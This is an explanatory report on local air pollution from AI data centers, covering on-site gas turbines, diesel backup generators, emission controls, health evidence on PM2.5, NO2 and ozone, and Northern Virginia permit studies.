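# Air pollution and other local harms from AI data centers

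## Why do AI data centers burn fuel on site, and what comes out of the exhaust?

A data center is a building that houses servers, data storage devices, and the network equipment that connects them. Organizations use data centers to store and process information, according to *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The chips that train and run AI models in an AI data center use a lot of power. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could need as much electricity at its peak as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

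Generating electricity for a data center pollutes the air in two places. Nationally, most of the pollution comes from power stations that feed the public grid, often far away, as the American Lung Association points out. The rest comes from engines and turbines beside the data center, and the people who live near them are the first to breathe it.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. Data centers accounted for half of the increase in US electricity demand in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in *Half of all new electricity demand in the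 U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026).

### Power that must not stop

Data centers typically aim to have power between 99.999% and 99.9999% of the time, according to the IEA, which allows roughly half a minute to five minutes of interruption a year. Few grids can guarantee that. Even in advanced economies, customers in areas with weak grids or frequent natural disasters lose power for 5 to 10 hours a year.

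A data center on the grid closes this gap with batteries and backup generators. The batteries take over at once when the supply fails and carry the load while the generators start. The generators are usually diesel engines, and a large site has dozens of them. Diesel can be stored in a tank, so the engines do not depend on a pipeline, and operators have little experience with cleaner backup at this scale (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Health-Informed Computing*).

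These diesel engines stand idle for nearly the whole year. In Virginia they often run for only 10 to 20 hours a year, mostly for maintenance, while a plant that supplies a data center's everyday electricity may run for all 8,760. The two often stand on the same property, and news coverage sometimes confuses them, but the diesels pollute in short, dirty bursts while the power plants pollute steadily.

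### Why developers build their own plants

Developers can build a data center in one to two years, but connecting a large one to the grid can take longer because utilities have queues of applicants and may need to build new lines first. Some developers therefore generate power on site. They may plan to do so permanently, or only as a "bridge" until the grid connection arrives, after which they keep the generators as backup. The largest working example the IEA identified in April 2026 was Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee owned by the AI developer xAI. It started on more than 400 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines and scaled them down once it had a 150 MW grid connection.

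On-site power is rarely cheaper than grid power. A gas turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year, so a data center that needs 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) must install 1.3 to 1.7 GW to run reliably. With turbines that are available 85% of the year, the IEA estimates that the electricity costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Large industrial customers in Texas or Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power.

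Buyers of new turbines can wait five years or more, and the IEA doubts that building on site is always faster than waiting for the grid. Developers can save time by leasing equipment that already exists. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that trailer-mounted turbines can arrive within months. Small units also help with reliability, since losing one of thirty matters less than losing one of three. Developers in a hurry therefore tend to end up with many small machines instead of one large, efficient plant.

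In August 2026 Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that keeps databases of power plants, counted 189 GW of US gas-fired capacity in development to power data centers directly, including 77 GW in Texas. The national total had nearly doubled in six months (Martos 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). The count is slightly broader than on-site generation because it includes any plant that serves data centers as its main load, even if the plant isn't behind the customer's own meter. The database generally has a 50 MW minimum, so it can miss small installations.

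Much of this capacity will probably never be built. Only 16.9 GW was under construction, nearly a quarter of the projects had no named start year, and more than half had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Even with the heaviest overbuilding, 189 GW of plant could carry about 110 GW of load, but Smith and colleagues expect all US data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW, and most of those data centers will be on the grid. The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, which is a small fraction of the plans but still a large amount of new combustion, some of it close to homes.

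### The machines

Four kinds of equipment do nearly all of this work.

A diesel engine squeezes air in a cylinder until the air is hot enough to ignite fuel on contact. The engine then injects diesel, which burns and drives a piston. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes average emission rates for such machines in a handbook known as AP-42. By those averages, a large diesel with no controls emits about ten times as much NOx per unit of fuel as a gas turbine with no controls. (NOx is short for nitrogen oxides, of which more below.)

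A gas reciprocating engine also has pistons, but it burns natural gas and lights it with a spark. Rich-burn engines take in just enough air to burn the gas. Lean-burn engines take in much more air, which cools the flame and usually lowers NOx, as EPA explains in *Natural Gas-fired Reciprocating Engines* (2024). Developers have turned to engines because manufacturers can deliver them faster than turbines. According to Martos, the capacity of engines planned for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW.

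In a simple-cycle gas turbine, a compressor forces air into a combustion chamber, and the hot gas spins a turbine. More than half of the turbine's power drives the compressor. The rest turns a generator, and the exhaust heat escapes. These turbines convert 15% to 42% of the fuel's energy into useful work, according to EPA's *Stationary Gas Turbines* (2000). Many of the turbines at data centers are "aeroderivative", meaning they are adapted from aircraft jet engines. They are light and reach full output in about five minutes.

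A combined-cycle plant uses the turbine's exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. That raises efficiency to between 38% and 60%. The flame is no cleaner, but going from 40% to 60% efficiency cuts fuel use, and therefore pollution, per MWh by a third. However, combined-cycle plants are big and slow to build. Engines and simple-cycle turbines make up nearly half of the generating technology in gas proposals tied to data centers, compared with 17% in other gas proposals worldwide.

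### What leaves the stack, and what forms later

NOx means nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO2). Nearly all the NOx from these machines forms when nitrogen and oxygen molecules from the air split apart and recombine in the hottest parts of a flame. The rate rises exponentially with temperature, and natural gas also burns hot enough to form NOx, so switching from diesel does not eliminate it. Most of the NOx leaves the stack as NO and turns outdoors into NO2, the form that health standards limit.

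Unlike NOx, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde form when fuel burns incompletely, for instance because the flame is too cool or the gas spends too little time in it. Measures that reduce NOx can therefore increase these pollutants. Injecting water into a turbine, for example, can cut NOx by 60% or more, but it raises carbon monoxide. Formaldehyde makes up about two-thirds of a gas-fired turbine's hazardous air pollutants, the toxic substances that the Clean Air Act lists by name.

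Piston engines can emit much more formaldehyde than turbines. EPA's average for uncontrolled two-stroke gas engines is nearly eighty times its figure for turbines, per unit of fuel. Two-stroke engines are a declining design used in the pipeline industry, so the ratio is only a rough guide to emissions from the newer engines that data centers buy.

Sulfur dioxide emissions depend only on the sulfur in the fuel. Pipeline gas contains almost none, and US rules have limited diesel for most stationary engines to 15 parts per million of sulfur since October 2010, according to DieselNet, a technical reference site. On-site equipment therefore emits little sulfur dioxide, although coal plants on the grid still emit a lot.

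Diesel engines emit PM2.5, particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, directly as soot. Gas turbines emit very little in solid form, but some of their exhaust leaves the stack as vapor and condenses into particles as it cools. More PM2.5 forms later, when NOx and sulfur dioxide react in the atmosphere to become nitrate and sulfate particles. Nitrate takes hours to form, so much of it appears far from the source.

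Ozone forms entirely in the open air, when sunlight drives reactions between NOx and volatile organic compounds, which are carbon-based vapors that include unburned fuel.

As a result, close neighbors get the soot, carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and NO2, while towns downwind, sometimes in another state, get more of the ozone and nitrate. All of these pollutants can harm health, though not equally or at the same doses.

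Emissions also depend on how the operator runs the turbines. EPA warns that turbines burn fuel less completely below about 80% of their rated output, or when the load keeps changing. AI data centers are prone to both. The IEA cites a block of AI training hardware whose demand jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. No turbine can follow a change that fast, so operators put batteries between the turbines and the hardware. And if a site with 30% to 70% spare capacity shares its load evenly among all its turbines, each one runs at 59% to 77% of its rating. An operator can avoid this by switching some turbines off, but the site then responds more slowly when a running one fails.

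### Cleaning the exhaust

The cheapest way to limit NOx is to keep the flame cooler by adding water or by mixing the gas with extra air before it burns. Reducing NOx much further usually requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which treats the exhaust after combustion.

An SCR system sprays ammonia into the exhaust, which then flows through a honeycomb coated with a catalyst. There the ammonia reacts with NOx and oxygen, mainly forming nitrogen and water. The exhaust typically has to be between 450 and 850°F (about 230 to 455°C). Above that range, both the NOx and the ammonia pass straight through. In 2000, EPA gave a typical NOx removal rate of 65% to 90% for turbines, and some recent systems do better. For large diesels, EPA's *Large Stationary Diesel And All Stationary Dual-fuel Engines* (2025) gives 80% to 95%.

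SCR lets some ammonia escape (called "slip"), which helps form fine particles downwind. Swings in load upset the balance between ammonia and NOx. When an engine starts cold for a short test, the catalyst is too cool to work for part of the test. SCR also does not remove carbon monoxide or formaldehyde. Those need an oxidation catalyst, which on a turbine removes more than 90% of the carbon monoxide and 85% to 90% of the formaldehyde. Rich-burn gas engines can use a three-way catalyst like the one in a car, which reduces both NOx and carbon monoxide without ammonia.

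Emission standards for diesel engines are usually referred to by "Tier". EPA signed the Tier 4 rule for non-road diesel engines in 2004 and phased it in between 2008 and 2015, according to the Power Sourcing Guide's *Emissions Reference Guide* (2024). Large Tier 4 generators generally use SCR to reduce NOx, often with an oxidation catalyst and a soot filter. Most backup generators in Northern Virginia are Tier 2 and lack this equipment. Han and colleagues attribute the preference for Tier 2 to the cost, complexity and operating constraints of Tier 4.

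Not every new turbine comes with SCR. EPA (2026) based its January 2026 standards for most new turbines on combustion controls and added SCR for only one subcategory.

### 100 megawatts for a year

Qiang and colleagues inventoried the mobile turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's Colossus 2. Turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) emitted an average of about 0.46 kg of NOx per MWh, compared with about 0.04 kg for turbines with SCR. The team estimated the regional grid's marginal rate, meaning the NOx from the power stations that respond when demand rises, at 0.18 kg per MWh.

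A plant that delivers a constant 100 MW for a year produces 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 MWh. Multiplying by each rate gives the annual total:

| Source of the electricity | NOx per MWh | NOx per year |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines without SCR | 0.46 kg | 403 metric tons |
| Regional grid, marginal rate | 0.18 kg | 158 metric tons |
| Turbines with SCR | 0.04 kg | 35 metric tons |

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes about 368 tons of NOx, or 91%. Per unit of electricity, an on-site plant can emit well over twice as much NOx as the grid without SCR, but less than a quarter as much with it. The equipment fits on a trailer, and 14 of the mobile units at Southaven have it.

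The rates are engineering estimates based on turbine models and operating records, because no hourly emissions data are published for the fleet. Stack tests elsewhere suggest they are about right. Those tests measured 0.36 and 0.38 kg for two water-injected turbines of a type used at Southaven, and about 0.02 kg for seven turbines with SCR in Abilene, Texas. A real data center would draw less than its maximum most of the time. At an average load of 75%, the figure the Electric Power Research Institute found at the very large sites it examined, the totals fall to about 302 and 26 tons.

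Diesel backup generators emit much more NOx per MWh than the turbines, but they can emit less over a year if they run rarely. EPA's average for large diesels with basic NOx controls works out to about 8 kg per MWh, though the tests behind it date from the 1990s or earlier and a modern engine should emit less. At that rate, 100 MW of diesels would emit as much NOx in one hour as the turbines without SCR emit in 17. If the diesels ran for 20 hours a year, they would emit about 16 tons, less than half the annual total from the turbines with SCR.

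## What does breathing this exhaust do to people?

The harm from a generator depends on how much of its exhaust people breathe, how long they breathe it, and how healthy they were to begin with. The evidence on the pollutants is very good, because researchers have followed tens of millions of people who breathe them from all sources. The evidence on people who live near power stations and refineries is much weaker. There is almost no evidence on people who live near data centers, so most claims about data centers and health rest on studies of these pollutants elsewhere.

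### Fine particles

Fine particles, known as PM2.5, account for most of the harm in nearly every estimate. In Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Michael Cork, a biostatistician who has modelled the pollution from several data center plants, attributes nearly 90% of the health impacts of air pollution to PM2.5. The particles are small enough to travel deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream, where they cause inflammation that strains the heart.

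The main evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a large group of people for years, estimate the PM2.5 where each person lives, and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier air after adjusting for age, income and other differences. EPA's *BenMAP User Manual* (2026), the guide to the agency's software for estimating health effects, describes the cohorts that EPA relies on. The largest, by Wu and colleagues, covers 68.5 million people in Medicare, the US insurance program for people aged 65 and over. Death rates in that cohort were 6.6% higher for every extra 10 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). Pope and colleagues studied US adults of all ages and found a 12% increase for the same rise in PM2.5.

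None of these studies are experiments, and people who live in dirtier air may also be poorer or smoke more. Medicare's records don't include smoking, but Pope and colleagues adjusted for the smoking habits and body weight of 635,539 people and found a larger effect than the Medicare study did, so smoking is an unlikely explanation. Wu and colleagues analyzed the Medicare data with five statistical models, three of them designed to separate cause from correlation, and got consistent results. EPA concluded in 2019 that long-term exposure to PM2.5 causes early death.

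The evidence on specific diseases is more uneven. In a cohort of Adventists, 81% of whom had never smoked, lung cancer was 46% more common for every extra 10 µg/m³. EPA also lists a 33% increase in dementia for every extra 2 µg/m³, pooled from four North American studies. At that rate, an extra 10 µg/m³ would quadruple the risk of dementia, which is hard to believe. The confidence interval is also wide (11% to 63%). The estimated effect on infant deaths is an increase, but the true effect could be zero.

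Short exposures also matter, particularly those from diesel generators that run for an hour at a time. Across 26 US communities, hospitals admitted 2.25% more people with heart attacks when the two-day average of PM2.5 rose by 10 µg/m³. A much larger analysis of Medicare claims found roughly half that increase. A small Boston study found 62% more heart attacks for a 20 µg/m³ rise, and a study around Seattle found no clear effect. *Short-term associations between air pollution and nocturnal cough frequency* reports that short-term effects on breathing are also less certain than the long-term damage.

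All these studies measured the ordinary mix of particles in the air, which includes soot, sulfate, nitrate, dust and traces of metal. Gas turbines contribute mainly nitrate. Health estimates for turbines usually assume that a microgram of nitrate is as harmful as a microgram of the mix, but nitrate may be more or less harmful than that. In the 26 communities, the harm seemed to depend on what the particles contained, as PM2.5 had a stronger effect on hospital admissions where it contained more nickel, arsenic and chromium.

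### Nitrogen dioxide, ozone and the carcinogens

NO2 inflames the airways. The EPA's 2016 review of nitrogen oxides concluded that short-term exposure causes asthma attacks and that long-term exposure probably causes some children to develop asthma. *Exposure to traffic-related air pollution and risk of development of childhood asthma* (Khreis, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) pooled the available studies and found that children's risk of developing asthma rose by about 5% for every 4 µg/m³ of NO2.

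The 5% figure comes from traffic exhaust, which contains soot and other pollutants along with NO2, so some of the effect may be due to the other pollutants. If so, the figure overstates the effect of NO2 from a gas turbine, which emits little soot. It would be a better guide to the effect of exhaust from a diesel generator.

Ozone also irritates the lungs. In laboratory experiments, healthy young adults who exercised for several hours in air with ozone near the US limit temporarily lost, on average, a few percent of the air they could breathe out in one second. A person with asthma has less lung function to spare. EPA's *COBRA User Manual* (2025), which documents a simpler tool for estimating the benefits of cleaner air, leaves out such changes because they are hard to value in money. Ozone may also shorten lives. Di, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare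 Population*, found that death rates were 1.1% higher for every extra 10 parts per billion of ozone.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies both diesel exhaust and formaldehyde as Group 1, or known human carcinogens. Opponents of data centers often mention this, as a witness did before the Wisconsin Legislature (2025). Group 1, which also includes sunlight, reflects the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not how much cancer a particular dose will cause. Much of the evidence comes from miners, truckers and railroad workers for diesel, and from factory workers and embalmers for formaldehyde. These workers breathed far more of the pollutants, for far longer, than someone who lives near a generator that runs for 20 hours a year. The risk to a neighbor is probably small, but it increases with the hours of operation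 and the number of engines.

### From exposure to deaths

To estimate how many people a plant will kill, analysts first model how much it raises PM2.5 in each place. Then they apply a formula:

extra deaths = baseline deaths × (1 − exp(−β × change in PM2.5))

Baseline deaths are the deaths that would normally occur in a year. The coefficient β (beta) comes from a cohort study and measures how steeply the death rate rises with PM2.5. It is the natural logarithm of the relative risk, divided by the change in PM2.5 to which that risk applies. For the Medicare cohort, the relative risk is 1.066 for a 10 µg/m³ increase, so β = ln(1.066) / 10 = 0.00639. For Pope and colleagues, the relative risk is 1.12 for the same increase, so β = ln(1.12) / 10 = 0.01133.

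Take a population of one million people, 9,000 of whom die in a normal year, and suppose that a power plant raises their average PM2.5 by 0.1 µg/m³. With the Medicare coefficient, the result is 9,000 × (1 − exp(−0.000639)), or about 6 extra deaths a year. With the higher one, it is about 10. EPA also uses an analysis by Chen and colleagues that combines eight cohorts from North America and Europe:

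| Study | People | Increase in death rate per 10 µg/m³ | β | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | US, 65 and over | 6.6% | 0.00639 | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Eight cohorts, adults | 10% | 0.00976 | 9 |
| Pope and colleagues | US, all adults | 12% | 0.01133 | 10 |

(The formula was designed to count deaths avoided when air gets cleaner. For a change this small, it gives practically the same answer in reverse.)

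The estimated number of deaths depends more on which study is used than on the statistical error within each one. The confidence interval published by Wu and colleagues gives 5.1 to 6.4 deaths, and the one published by Pope and colleagues gives 6.9 to 12.6, so the two ranges don't overlap. The choice of study also mattered at Southaven, where Qiang and colleagues' estimate rose from 4.4 deaths a year to about 8.5 when they switched to a newer cohort.

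Wu and colleagues studied only people aged 65 and over, so their coefficient strictly applies only to deaths in that age group. If three-quarters of the 9,000 deaths were in that group, the estimate would fall from 6 to about 4.

For changes this small, the formula is almost linear, so doubling the added PM2.5 roughly doubles the deaths. A tiny increase spread over a very large population can therefore kill more people than a big increase in one neighborhood, even though the risk to each person in that neighborhood rises more.

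Nobody could find these 6 to 10 deaths by looking at death certificates, because in a population with 9,000 deaths a year, chance alone typically changes the total by about 95 from one year to the next. The estimate can still be right even though doctors could not identify which people died from the exhaust.

### Why meeting the standard doesn't mean zero risk

Scientists often describe PM2.5 as having "no threshold", meaning that they have looked for a concentration below which it is harmless and have not found one. Chen and colleagues found effects down to 3.7 µg/m³, the lowest level in their data, and nobody really knows whether PM2.5 is harmful below that.

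Air quality standards limit the total concentration of a pollutant in an area. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set them with "an adequate margin of safety", which does not mean zero risk. When EPA lowered the annual PM2.5 limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³ in 2024, it expected the change to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths that the old limit would have allowed (Healio, 2024).

The formula depends on the change in PM2.5, not the starting level. If a new power plant raises the average from 8.0 to 8.1 µg/m³, the area still meets a limit of 9, but the estimate for a million people is 6 to 10 additional deaths a year.

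An extra microgram of PM2.5 may do more harm where the air is cleaner. Di and colleagues found that death rates rose by 13.6% per 10 µg/m³ among people exposed to less than 12 µg/m³, compared with 7.3% for everyone in the study. Advisers to the UK government have noted that if the curve relating exposure to deaths is steeper at low concentrations, estimates of deaths in cleaner places would go up. Policymakers might then have reason to favor those places over more polluted ones, which would widen inequalities in exposure. But the shape of the curve at low concentrations is still uncertain, and in the analysis by Chen and colleagues it depends heavily on a single US cohort.

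Some people also face a higher risk than average. Di and colleagues found a higher risk of death from PM2.5 among men, Black people, and people poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. Cork adds children, the elderly, and people who are already ill to the list of those at higher risk.

### People who live near power plants

If pollution from power plants makes people ill, those who live near the plants should be hospitalized more often. Liu, Lessner and Carpenter (2012), in *Association between Residential Proximity to Fuel-Fired Power Plants and Hospitalization Rate*, tested this in New York State outside New York City. They collected hospital records from 1993 to 2008 and sorted ZIP codes by whether they contained a plant that burned coal, oil, gas, landfill gas or solid waste. Because toxic waste sites might also cause disease, they put ZIP codes with those sites into separate groups.

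People aged 10 and over in ZIP codes with a power plant but no waste site were hospitalized more often for respiratory disease than those in ZIP codes with neither. Their hospitalization rates were 11% higher for asthma, 15% higher for acute respiratory infections, and 17% higher for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, race, median income and whether the area was urban. If the plants caused the whole difference, they would account for roughly 56 extra asthma hospitalizations and 200 extra COPD hospitalizations a year for every 100,000 people.

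There are good reasons to doubt that they did. Only 32 ZIP codes had a power plant and no waste site, compared with 841 that had neither. The researchers had no data on smoking, the main cause of COPD in the United States, and a ZIP code's median income is only a crude measure of poverty. They also didn't measure anyone's exposure. Pollution from a tall stack can pass over people in its own ZIP code and reach people in the next one, who would be counted as unexposed. Misclassifying people this way usually hides a real effect, but differences in smoking and poverty could create a false one.

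The results for children are also odd, since one would expect young children to be among the most sensitive. Among children under 10, hospitalizations were only 1% higher for asthma and 3% higher for respiratory infections, and neither difference was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues describe studies of this kind as "hypothesis generating", which seems about right.

The plants also differed from those at data centers. Many burned coal or oil, which release much more sulfur dioxide than gas turbines do. But turbines on trailers have much shorter stacks, so more of their exhaust may stay near the ground. Because of these differences, the 11% to 17% range doesn't predict the effect in Memphis or Northern Virginia.

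Comparing people's health before and after a pollution source shuts down is a stronger way to study the question, because the neighbors and their incomes and habits stay largely the same. *Health Effects of Living Near Petroleum and Biofuel Refineries*, a review, describes a study of this kind in Oakville, Canada, a city of 160,000, where hospitalization rates for respiratory disease were lower after a refinery closed. A refinery is quite different from a gas turbine, but the same method would work for both. *A Review of the Epidemiological Methods Used to Investigate the Health Impacts* of industrial pollution recommends more closure studies. It also recommends studying many sites at once, since researchers who pick one site because its residents are worried may be picking a place where illness is high by chance. Colossus 1 might be a candidate for a closure study, because xAI scaled down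 its turbines there after the grid connection arrived.

### Research on data centers themselves

*Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) reports that MIT researchers attributed an estimated 650 deaths in 2023 to data centers' electricity use. This and other estimates of deaths from data centers come from models that combine emissions, weather and formulas like the one above, and no one has checked them against the health of people who live near data centers.

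The closest thing to such a check is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Data Center Expansion and its Effects on Local Health and Pollution* (Kamal, 2026). Kamal used difference-in-differences, which here compares how counties with data centers changed over time with how other counties changed over the same period. Kamal found that data centers significantly increased PM2.5 in urban counties, but found no significant effect on health.

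Neither result is strong evidence. Difference-in-differences removes permanent differences between counties, such as one always having had more smokers, but not changes that arrive with data centers. Those changes include construction, traffic and other new industry, any of which could raise PM2.5.

One would expect the lack of an observed health effect even if the pollution were doing harm, because counties are large and most residents live nowhere near a data center. In a county of one million people, PM2.5 would have to rise by roughly 2 to 3 µg/m³ before the extra deaths exceeded twice the normal random variation. Combining many counties helps, but the effect would still be hard to see, and chronic diseases take years to develop. Kamal suggests that the effect on health may not be measurable yet.

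In *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, EDGI, a research group that tracks federal environmental data, found unusually high levels of PM2.5, NO2 and diesel particles within a mile of these data centers, and higher levels for people of color than for white people. But it compared places at one point in time. Developers often build in cities and industrial areas where the air was already bad, so the data centers may have contributed little to the higher pollution nearby.

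*Data Centers* (2026), which argues against generalizing from Northern Virginia to Brazil and elsewhere, points out that a community's concern about its health does not scientifically demonstrate harm. But hardly anyone has looked for harm, so the lack of a demonstration isn't reassuring. Dan Costa, who studied air pollution and health at EPA for about 35 years, wants the agency to measure what these sources emit and work out the local and regional health effects, according to the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff.

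### What residents report

Much of the public debate relies on individual stories. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) describes a resident of Boxtown, a neighborhood near Colossus 1, who had a severe asthma attack, their first in 15 years. *Youth Activism Pushes Memphis Fight Against Elon Musk's xAI Data Center* (Zissu, 2026), written for a campaign group, describes a Memphis activist who spent six days in the hospital with asthma.

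These accounts are plausible, because NO2 triggers asthma attacks and residents may notice a problem long before anyone installs a monitor. But asthma attacks were common in Memphis before xAI arrived. The AAFA (2025), a US asthma charity, ranked the city second in the country for emergency room visits for asthma. With so many attacks, some people will have their worst one in years soon after any new plant opens, even if the plant didn't cause it. Boxtown also has many other sources of pollution, which are difficult to tell apart (Center for Health Journalism, *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*, 2026).

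Some symptoms may come from noise rather than exhaust. CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* describes Southaven residents who blamed turbine noise for their migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights.

Systematic records would be more useful than scattered stories. *The West Dallas environmental health project* describes a survey in an industrial part of Dallas, Texas, where trained volunteers went door to door with a standard health questionnaire and got answers from 86 households. About 60% of respondents rated the local air quality as low or very low. However, people who are ill or worried may be more willing to answer, and a survey at one moment can't show what changed.

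No comparable survey of a data center's neighbors seems to exist. A good one would begin before the turbines start running and include a similar neighborhood farther away. If residents also recorded the date and time of their symptoms, researchers could compare them with the wind direction and the hours when the turbines ran. An asthma attack on a day when the wind blew the exhaust away from the resident's home would also count as evidence.

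## How much do backup diesel generators pollute in practice?

Northern Virginia has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, and most of the research on their generators comes from there. By September 2025, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) had issued permits for 5,447 data center generators in Loudoun County alone, according to The BayNet, a regional news site. Together they could supply more than 13.6 GW, over seven times the capacity of Virginia's North Anna nuclear plant.

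Counts of backup generators at Virginia's data centers keep rising. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* gave about 9,000, of which around 8,000 were Tier 2. The Washington Post's *As data centers boom, Virginians breathe the exhaust of 10,000 diesel generators* counted 10,500 in 2026, and Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers* puts the number of permitted generators at over 13,000. The highest figure may include generators that have been permitted but not yet installed.

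### When the engines run

Operators regularly run each generator to check that it works, usually for 15 or 30 minutes. Virginia's permits prohibit these tests during the hours when commuter traffic is already polluting the air.

Outages are less predictable but mostly short. In a December 2024 study by JLARC, the research arm of Virginia's legislature, most data center operators reported zero to two minor outages per site over two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours, according to Inside Climate News. Operators told JLARC they wanted generators for outages lasting days, but they rarely used them that way.

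Long outages do happen. In the summer of 2025 a fire knocked out a substation in the middle of Loudoun's "Data Center Alley", and the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days, according to DEQ. In July 2026 a power failure at a Vantage data center in Sterling, also in Loudoun, kept its generators running for almost 24 hours, Northern Virginia Magazine reports.

The third reason to run a generator is that the grid is short of power. A data center that switches to its own generators leaves more electricity for other customers. Grid operators have become much more interested in this since 2025, as the winter storm of January 2026 showed.

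### Why permits allow so much more than the engines emit

An air permit has to cover an unusually bad year. In Virginia, a Tier 2 generator without added pollution controls may run for up to 500 hours in emergencies, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. A generator that runs for 20 hours emits roughly 4% of what it would emit in 500 hours, and one that runs for 35 hours emits about 7%. An operator has good reason to want the extra hours, since a five-day outage would use 120 hours.

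Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) also found that actual emissions across the region were 4% to 7% of permitted ones. VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions* adds that most data centers run their generators "about 5% of the time". Taken literally, that would be 438 hours a year, which can't be right for engines that emit 5% of what their permits allow. It probably means 5% of the permitted time. The Washington Post's figure of less than an hour a week, or under 52 hours a year, fits much better.

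Some alarming comparisons are misleading because they use permitted emissions rather than actual ones. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* points out that Amazon's permits in Northern Virginia allow 4,200 tons of NOx a year, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant emits. If Amazon emits the same fraction of its limit as the region's data centers overall, it emits about 170 to 290 tons a year, less than a 100 MW gas turbine plant without SCR would.

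The permitted figure still matters because Amazon may legally emit that much, and residents have no guarantee that the engines will keep running as little as they do now.

### The VCU study

*Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026) mapped the emissions of 138 data centers in Arlington, Fairfax, Loudoun and Prince William counties and the five independent cities among them, using DEQ's records of each center's permitted and actual emissions. The "actual" figures are almost certainly what operators reported to the state, rather than measurements taken at the exhaust.

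The number of buildings is much higher than 138, because one permit can cover a whole campus. A single Amazon permit in Loudoun lists seven data centers, according to Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026).

Emissions of all three pollutants in the study more than doubled between 2015 and 2023. The table compares them with those of the region's other point sources, meaning stationary facilities such as power plants. (VCU News calls the second pollutant "nitrous oxide", which is a different gas. The study is about NOx.)

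| Pollutant | Growth, 2015 to 2023 | Share of point-source emissions now | Share if every data center emitted its permitted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 196% | 3% | 49% |
| NOx | 111% | 11% | 74% |
| Particulate matter | 139% | 3% | 50% |

The NOx figures are consistent with each other. If other sources stayed the same, data centers would have to emit about 23 times as much as they do now to go from 11% to 74% of the total. Their current emissions are therefore just over 4% of the limit.

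The worst case in the last column would require nearly every generator in Northern Virginia to use up its permit in the same year. I would be surprised to see that, and

 even a week-long blackout of the whole region would use only 168 of the 500 hours. But the regional average hides big differences. Some facilities already emit 30% or more of what their permits allow.

A single data center is a minor source of pollution, as Pitt and colleagues acknowledge. But in some neighborhoods near many data centers, residents' exposure to the data centers' emissions matches or exceeds their exposure to emissions from the Possum Point power station, a large gas-fired plant in Prince William County. The ten most affected neighborhoods are all in Loudoun and Prince William. Arlington, which is densely populated, has no data centers.

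Damian Pitt, who led the study, told VCU News that people would be better off living next to a gas plant than next to a group of data centers, judging by total annual pollution. Total tonnage is a crude measure of harm, though, because a ton of soot is much worse for health than a ton of carbon monoxide.

The researchers then compared their pollution maps with census maps. Areas with lower household incomes, less education and more renters tended to have more carbon monoxide and NOx from data centers. They found no such link with race. EDGI did find higher pollution for people of color when it compared neighborhoods near data centers, but it included pollution from all sources, while the VCU researchers counted only what the data centers emit.

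Loudoun is one of the richest counties in the United States, so a neighborhood there can be poorer than the ones around it and still be well off. The correlation with income also can't show whether developers chose poorer areas, whether land there was cheaper or already zoned for industry, or whether richer people moved away.

### A small source or a large one?

JLARC called backup generators a "relatively small contributor to regional air pollution" and concluded that existing regulations "largely curb adverse impacts". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group that represents companies including Google and Meta, cites the first finding in Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026).

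The VCU figures support JLARC on the regional total. Pitt and colleagues calculated that if data centers emitted as much as their permits allow, they would produce 33% of the region's NOx, including NOx from vehicles. That is about half as much as all other sources combined. Data centers currently emit about one twenty-third of that maximum, or roughly 2% of the region's NOx, which is far less than cars and trucks emit.

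The two studies differ mostly in what they compare. Two percent of a region's NOx is a small share, and the regional share is a sensible measure for ozone. It is less useful for the soot and NO2 that close neighbors breathe, because clean air elsewhere in the region doesn't reduce their exposure. JLARC was also describing how operators use their generators now, while much of the concern in the VCU study is about how they could use them.

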